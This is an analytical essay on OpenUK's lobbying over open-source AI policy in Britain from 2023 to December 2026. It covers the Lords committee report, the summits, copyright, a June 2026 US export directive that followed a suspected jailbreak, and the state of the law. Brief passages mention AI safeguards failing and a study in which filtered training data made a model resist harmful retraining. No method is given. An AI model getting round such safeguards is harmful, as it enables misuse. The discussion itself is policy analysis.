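The best reply to all this is that closed models' safeguards fail too, as AISI's work on GPT-5.5 showed. Another reply is that developers may learn to build open models that are harder to misuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, a project involving AISI, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model then resisted retraining much better than one with ordinary safeguards, although a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt. If the method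 works for larger models, a government could require it before release and still allow open weights. This would restrict release, but in a way that open developers could comply with.

A law that regulates how models are used must also hold someone responsible. OpenUK told the Lords that almost all open source licences disclaim the developer's liability as far as the law allows, which leaves the business using the model more exposed. Zoë Webster of BT complained to the committee that her company might be held responsible for faults in a model without knowing its training data or how it was tested. The committee wanted the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to review liability for both open and closed models.

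### The trouble with acceptable-use policies

OpenUK's main proposal for reducing misuse is a code of conduct. In its evidence, OpenUK pairs this with acceptable-use policies like Llama 2's. The problem, as with Brock's praise for that policy, is that a licence with such limits would not be open source.

One solution is to keep the code of conduct separate from the licence. Falcon could then remain open source under Apache 2.0, and the code of conduct would be advice to anyone who downloaded the model. Responsible companies might follow it, but the critics were worried about other users. Parliament could instead ban the harmful uses. OpenUK says that laws override licences, so a ban would leave the licence intact, but the policy would then do little more than remind users of the law.

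Making a use policy a condition of release would be worse for OpenUK because it would restrict the most open releases the most. A developer could publish a model under Llama 2's restrictive terms but not under a pure open source licence. OpenUK does not make clear in its evidence which of these arrangements it means.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

In 2023 OpenUK argued that every country except the United States, and possibly China, would need open AI to control its technological future. The committee also feared dependence and asked the government to study the case for a British language model. Camrose told the committee that he saw advantages in principle but wanted to wait for the evidence.

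According to OpenUK, which relies on a blog post by Anthropic, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 restricting Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to American citizens, after seeing evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide. Selected American companies regained access on 24 June, and on 30 June the government lifted the restriction for everywhere except China. OpenUK's report sometimes calls the measure an executive order, and Drayson says in it that the ban lasted a month, although by the report's dates it lasted 18 days.

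Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who maintains widely used open source software, told OpenUK that losing Fable had stopped him scanning his projects for security flaws, so he had to wait for other people to report them. He switched to a DeepSeek model on his own machines, which was expensive to set up, and conceded that in the long run this replaces one dependency with another.

His new dependency is still less severe, because DeepSeek can stop publishing models but cannot take back the copy he has. This permanence makes open weights safer to rely on, but it also makes them dangerous in the wrong hands. It would be hard to design a rule that reduced the danger without also making the weights less reliable for users like him.

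However, this protection weakens as the downloaded copy becomes outdated. According to OpenUK, Alibaba has begun to offer its newest Qwen generation only through its own online service, while older versions remain free to download. Open weights also don't protect the supply of chips and electricity. OpenUK acknowledges this and notes that the United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China.

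The June directive is a strong argument for having open models available, but a much weaker one against testing them before release. The US government acted because it suspected a fault in the safeguards, and Anthropic could respond by withdrawing the models. It could not have done so if the weights had been published. Whether people count this for or against openness will depend on whether they think Washington overreacted or the fault was serious.

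### What the Lords committee concluded

The committee published its report on 2 February 2024. OpenUK's web page *House of Lords, “Large language models and generative AI”* wrongly gives the date as 15 November 2024. The committee wrote of "open access" models because people disagreed about what "open source" meant in AI. It feared both a market controlled by a few closed developers and the "uncontrollable proliferation" of dangerous open models. It thought banning open models entirely would be disproportionate and probably ineffective.

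The committee wanted the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy, favour neither open nor closed models, and avoid stifling low-risk open developers. It asked AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, to develop ways of tracking models after release and to review how far it was safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model.

For "high-risk high-impact" models, the committee went well beyond a code of conduct. It recommended compulsory safety tests, with the results going to the government, and powers to suspend a release, recall a model or order websites to remove it. It considered voluntary agreements inadequate, partly because a company's leadership could change overnight, as OpenAI's nearly had. But it warned that the tests must not create undue barriers, particularly for open developers.

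OpenUK says the report mentions it ten times, though most of these mentions are footnotes. The passage OpenUK quotes summarises its vehicle comparison and its call for nuanced rules. The committee's next paragraph calls for a "nuanced and iterative approach", so OpenUK could fairly feel the peers had listened. But the peers rejected its view that existing law and a code would be enough for the most powerful models.

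In the government's reply, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan (2024) agreed that open-source AI would help competition and promised that any rules for highly capable models would try to spare valuable open-source work. She said that the most powerful systems might need binding requirements, but that the government would not rush to legislate.

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, said in a debate on 21 November 2024 that ministers "must avoid policies that limit open-source AI development", according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI* notes that OpenUK had shortlisted her for its AI award, alongside Stability AI and the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, who had both given evidence to her inquiry. Her committee had largely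 set out her view nine months earlier, so the shortlisting does not explain it.

In the same speech, Stowell still allowed for compulsory tests but asked the minister to confirm that they would apply only to the largest and riskiest models. Most British developers could then publish their models without a test, but a developer that built a model as capable as Kimi K3 might well have to pass one first.

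## What OpenUK asked of British governments, and what it got

The Lords inquiry was one part of OpenUK's lobbying on AI. Since the autumn of 2023, OpenUK has also asked ministers to consult open source specialists, settle the law on training data, use more open source in government, write openness into their AI strategy and, most recently, support a national foundation for open projects. Ministers have done some of this, but there is very little evidence that they did it because OpenUK asked.

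### A voice at Bletchley

The British government held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, for about 100 people. Brock was probably not among them. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026*, the three-year retrospective on Llama 2, says she attended the later summits in Paris and Delhi, but does not say that she attended Bletchley or whether the government invited OpenUK. She spoke that week at the AI Fringe, a series of events alongside the summit, and OpenUK lists press coverage quoting her there on opening up AI.

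OpenUK also had a survey to show ministers. According to Digitalisation World's *75% of business professionals want LLMs to be open*, three-quarters of respondents wanted companies to open up their large language models so that people and firms in Britain could use the technology. 83% thought open models were important for transparency and security in business, and 92% thought it was important to know what data a model was trained on. The published results omit the sample size and how OpenUK found the respondents, so readers cannot tell how well the respondents represent British business.

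The wording is also a problem, because the statement that 75% agreed with mentions a benefit of opening models and none of the risks. Most respondents also took openness to mean many good things, including collaboration (86%) and protection against bias (78%). Someone who wanted a fairer model and a clearer explanation of its decisions could easily have agreed without wanting anyone to publish the weights. The survey is fair evidence that business people like the idea of openness, but weak evidence of whether they would accept the risks that worried the delegates at Bletchley.

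The summit produced the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and governments agreed to cooperate on the risks of the most advanced AI. Brock, quoted in ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, said the agreement needed practical detail and that open source and open data businesses should help supply it. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* judged that her argument had made little headway at the summit.

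OpenUK has since claimed that only the French and Chinese delegations mentioned open source at Bletchley, once each. *AI Action Summit* (2025), OpenUK's report from Paris, qualified the claim with "the story goes", but by July 2026 OpenUK was stating it as fact.

The claim is wrong, at least as a description of the whole summit. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's official record of the first day, shows that open models were on the agenda or in the chair's summary at four of the eight roundtables. One group accepted that open models help research but warned that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after release. Another noted how quickly such models spread between countries. The scientists wanted to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly".

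The Chinese participants raised open-source AI more than once, and they disagreed about it. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister, called for AI technology to be available to the public on open-source terms. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired one of the roundtables, said his generation had benefited greatly from Linux but wondered whether the same approach could continue with large models. The official record is more awkward for OpenUK than its own account, because delegates did discuss open models and many considered them a hazard.

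### Lawful training data

Within two weeks of the summit, OpenUK signed a joint letter to the government with the IP Federation, Wikimedia UK, the Entrepreneurs Network and others. The letter was about text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of material. Developers copy huge numbers of books, articles and images to train a model, which normally requires the copyright owners' permission. British law had an exception for non-commercial research but no clear equivalent for commercial developers.

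The signatories wanted the government to "avoid frictions around using data necessary to develop safe AI" (Hornstein 2023, *Give AI systems safe access to public data, government urged*). They proposed a code of practice confirming that developers could analyse material lawfully available to the public without buying a licence from every owner. Otherwise, they argued, the costs would fall hardest on small firms and hinder open source development (quoted in ITPro, *UK risks “becoming unmoored” in global AI race*). This is plausible, because a large American company can pay for licences and lawyers, while a volunteer project usually can't. A project that discloses its training data is also easier to sue.

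Authors, musicians and publishers object that copyright exists to make others ask permission. A company is not free to copy a newspaper article into a commercial product just because anyone can read it online. If developers needed no licence, most copyright owners would have nothing to bargain with. Open-weight models make this worse for them, since no court order can remove their work from copies people have already downloaded.

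OpenUK replies that ministers wrongly treat the dispute as one between the creative industries and AI companies, when researchers and open source developers also need the data. That is true, but it does not settle what authors should get in return for the use of their work.

Neither Conservative nor Labour ministers have settled the matter. Labour's consultation closed on 25 February 2025, but in July 2026 OpenUK described the law as still unresolved, with more consultation under way. By then, nearly three years after the letter, its signatories had received neither the clarification nor the code.

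OpenUK suggests that the delay has already led OpenAI to withdraw its Stargate investment from Britain. The evidence for this is thin, because OpenAI blamed energy prices and regulation, and OpenUK only believes that "regulation" meant copyright. OpenUK also dates the withdrawal to March 2025, six months before the date it gives for the original commitment.

### Inspect and the Open Manifesto

In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, its software for testing language models, under the open source MIT licence. Brock called this "a stroke of genius" in Computing's *How the UK can stay one move ahead in AI policy chess* (2024). The same day Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised "a very high bar for any restrictions on open source" and confirmed that he would not legislate on AI.

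In BetaNews' *A practical solution to the AI challenge*, Brock said she was enthusiastic about Inspect because AI companies could read the code and connect their own systems to it, other organisations could test models that AISI had no time for, and the British software might become the world's default. She added that AISI had released ordinary software, not an AI model. Inspect also works on closed models, and it makes compulsory testing before release more practical. OpenUK had avoided discussing that policy in its evidence to the Lords.

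Brock did not claim in either article that the release was OpenUK's idea. AISI had a good reason of its own for the release, since it had said it could not test everything itself. Sunak's promise was close to what OpenUK wanted, but he lost the general election less than two months later.

OpenUK launched its latest Open Manifesto hours before the polls closed, according to ITPro's *New UK government should embrace open source, says industry non-profit* (2024). That was too late to influence any party's programme, though Brock had been promoting its main demands since May. OpenUK wanted more training in open source skills, particularly in rural areas; better management of open source across the public sector; and open source tools for AI safety. It also wanted any AI law to deal with the legality of copying data from the web.

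The manifesto also warned ministers against open washing. National Technology News' *UK government needs to avoid ‘open washing’ in AI Act* describes OpenUK's concern that legislation might imply that technology was open source when it did not meet the definition. No British AI act followed, but the government made the same mistake elsewhere. The UK government's *UK’s best AI engineers can apply now to build tech* invited engineers to spend a year building public tools with "open-source AI models like Meta's Llama 3.5". Meta paid for the fellowship with a $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. OpenUK counts the fellowship as a sign of ministerial support. Its 2026 report correctly describes Llama as open innovation, but does not mention that the government wrongly called it open source.

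Labour had seemed friendly before the election. Chi Onwurah, then a shadow minister, told OpenUK's conference in February 2024 that the party strongly supported open source. Since then, OpenUK's firmest link to official work has been its collaboration with UKRI on open source guidance for the public sector, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenUK calls for a UK version of the Linux Foundation*. The guidance covers procurement and aims to make officials more aware of open source projects. Brock already advised UKRI on digital infrastructure, which gave her access. Officials can ignore the guidance, so it is a modest gain.

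### A place in AI strategy

The Labour government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. The plan, by the investor Matt Clifford, had 50 recommendations on matters such as computing capacity, data sharing and the use of AI in public services. OpenUK complained that open source was "glaringly missing" from the plan.

OpenUK found more support for open source abroad. It reported that speakers at the Paris summit in February 2025 used the term "open source" constantly, starting with the opening remarks. Funders launched a public interest AI foundation called Current AI with €400 million, and a project called ROOST, which makes open source safety tools, with $30 million. In its report, published the day the summit closed, OpenUK said openness had taken "centre stage". In 2026 it conceded that the summit's final statement, which Britain had refused to sign, did not include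 open source.

The statement from the Delhi summit in February 2026, which 89 countries and organisations endorsed, was the first from any of these summits to mention open source. OpenUK complained in its report from Delhi that people used the term loosely, and warned that projects would not bring the expected benefits unless they kept to the basic principles of open source. Sarvam, a state-backed Indian company, presented two models as closed at the summit and released them under an open source licence some weeks later.

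Brock attended both summits, but the change in mood has more obvious causes than OpenUK. DeepSeek released R1 three weeks before the Paris summit, and President Macron's government was already keen on open source. Linda Griffin of Mozilla told Computer Weekly that the subject was unavoidable in Delhi partly because poorer countries increasingly saw open models as their only real chance to compete.

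The British government made its own offer to open-source AI developers on 10 June 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised the winners of a weekend hackathon 160,000 GPU-hours on public computers, worth just over £500,000 (UK government, *New backing for open-source AI builders*, 2026). A GPU-hour is an hour's use of one of the processors that run AI models. The winners would also get mentoring and, according to Alford's *Open Source AI Builder Pack* (2026), published nine days later, some cash.

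This is small next to what the government offers start-ups in general. Sovereign AI, the state's AI investment fund, lets a single company apply for up to a million GPU-hours, over six times what all the hackathon winners share. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU-hours. The average applicant therefore asked for about twice the entire open-source fund. The hackathon projects were mostly small tools, such as one that finds the nearest library or public toilet in London, so they may not need more, but an open-source developer could not train a competitive large model with this much compute.

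Narayan also created an Open-Source AI Dev Board, which gives ten British developers direct access to him. All ten must be under 30, so Brock and most of the veterans who advise OpenUK could not apply. OpenUK hoped that the government would add more experienced people, and by July it doubted whether the board would survive the change of prime minister. OpenUK also misdated the announcement to June 2025, a year too early. The government named Nvidia as its hackathon partner and did not mention OpenUK. ITPro's *The UK is betting big on the power of open source AI* (2026) did cite an OpenUK statistic, that more than 38,000 British developers contributed to open source projects in the first quarter of 2026.

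That same month UKRI launched two AI research labs, whose aims include developing open-source British technology and reducing reliance on large technology companies. OpenUK's complaint that open source is absent from British AI policy was fair in January 2025, but by July 2026 it was too sweeping, because the government was funding open source, though with little money and no overall plan.

### A British Linux Foundation

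OpenUK made its largest request in July 2026, when Brock asked Andy Burnham's new government to support a British counterpart to the Linux Foundation, the American non-profit that looks after Linux and many other open source projects. Such a foundation holds a project's assets, manages its governance, and organises training and events. Competing companies can then build on the project without one of them controlling it. Brock told Computer Weekly that she wanted "a technical base" run by experienced open source people, not another laboratory or policy group.

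Her case follows from her advice against building large new models. A small team can afford to write the software around a model, such as tools that give an agent a memory, let it use other programs and limit what it may do. She argues that British developers are good at this but that American foundations end up holding the results. Her favourite example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. She says it was created in Britain, and the Linux Foundation now governs it. China has had its own national body, the Open Atom Foundation, for several years.

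OpenUK supports its economic case by citing a February 2026 report in which the Tony Blair Institute argued that countries unable to compete on the largest models can still gain most of the value, because that value will come from adapting and using them.

It is less clear that a foundation would keep the value in Britain. Brock wants the country to stop giving its technology to others to "hold, manage and monetise", but, as she points out, open source is available to competitors too. A British foundation might bring some jobs and more influence over technical standards, but it could not stop an American cloud company from making most of the money.

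Developers would also have to choose the new body. Large technology companies already back the American foundations, and OpenClaw, the most popular British project, has set up its own foundation. In her introduction to the report, Brock gives no budget and names no project that would move. The people best placed to run the new body would come from the circle around OpenUK, so OpenUK has an interest in the idea.

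Two contributors to the same report raise further difficulties. Anil Madhavapeddy, the Cambridge professor who lost access to Claude Fable under the June export directive, believes countries "must ultimately have sovereign models built on open training data". Tools alone would leave Britain dependent on whoever supplies the models. Sachiko Muto, chair of OpenForum Europe, a Brussels group that campaigns for open technology, describes a study of 16 digitally advanced countries. Almost all had open source policies, but the results varied enormously because officials often used the exceptions to buy closed products. On her evidence, changing what the British state buys might do more for open source than a new institution.

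Computer Weekly's report of the proposal includes no response from the government. Burnham had only just taken office and was breaking up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had led on AI. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* explains that AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which also got a new AI Taskforce. Support for new industries went to an enlarged business department, and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026) reports that Narayan kept the AI brief, which was split between the Cabinet Office and the business department, and gained the right to attend Cabinet. OpenUK welcomed his promotion, but the foundation it proposed would concern all three departments, and none has an obvious duty to take it up.

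By the time Brock made her proposal, the government had also begun to do what she advised against, announcing an investment in a large British model from a consortium called Lumen. OpenUK says a founding team member at Cosine, the company backing it, has indicated that the model will not be open source.

### The state of the law in December 2026

Britain still has no law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Labour announced an AI bill in the 2024 King's Speech but never introduced it. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was still struggling in October to agree on how far any rules should go.

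Narayan promised that month to "legislate wherever necessary". In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he also said that Britain could not act alone as "an isolated island", partly because capable models "are distributed openly". He had praised open development in June.

A few days later the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These powers could matter a good deal to open developers if ministers used them to test models before release.

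On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI safety rules. They include a lack of safety evidence before release, no power to halt a model's deployment, and weak safeguards for "irreversible release", of which publishing weights is the obvious example. The committee worried in particular about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released. In 2024 the Lords had balanced similar fears against the danger of a few closed companies controlling the market. The MPs' summary gives much less space to that danger.

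Ministers have so far resisted. They want an international agreement first and hope to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to get one, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected both a frontier AI law and a legal duty to test models before release. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported him saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) described his main fear as being that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also worried that American companies would stop giving AISI early access to theirs.

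OpenUK therefore got what it wanted on release restrictions, but for reasons largely unrelated to its own arguments. Reynolds fears offending companies that can cut off Britain's access to their models, and those are mainly the closed developers. Moonshot, for example, cannot take Kimi K3 back from the British firms that have downloaded it. A rule that applied only to open-weight models would put much less of Britain's access at risk. His argument therefore gives open developers little protection if ministers decide to act on the MPs' concern about irreversible release.
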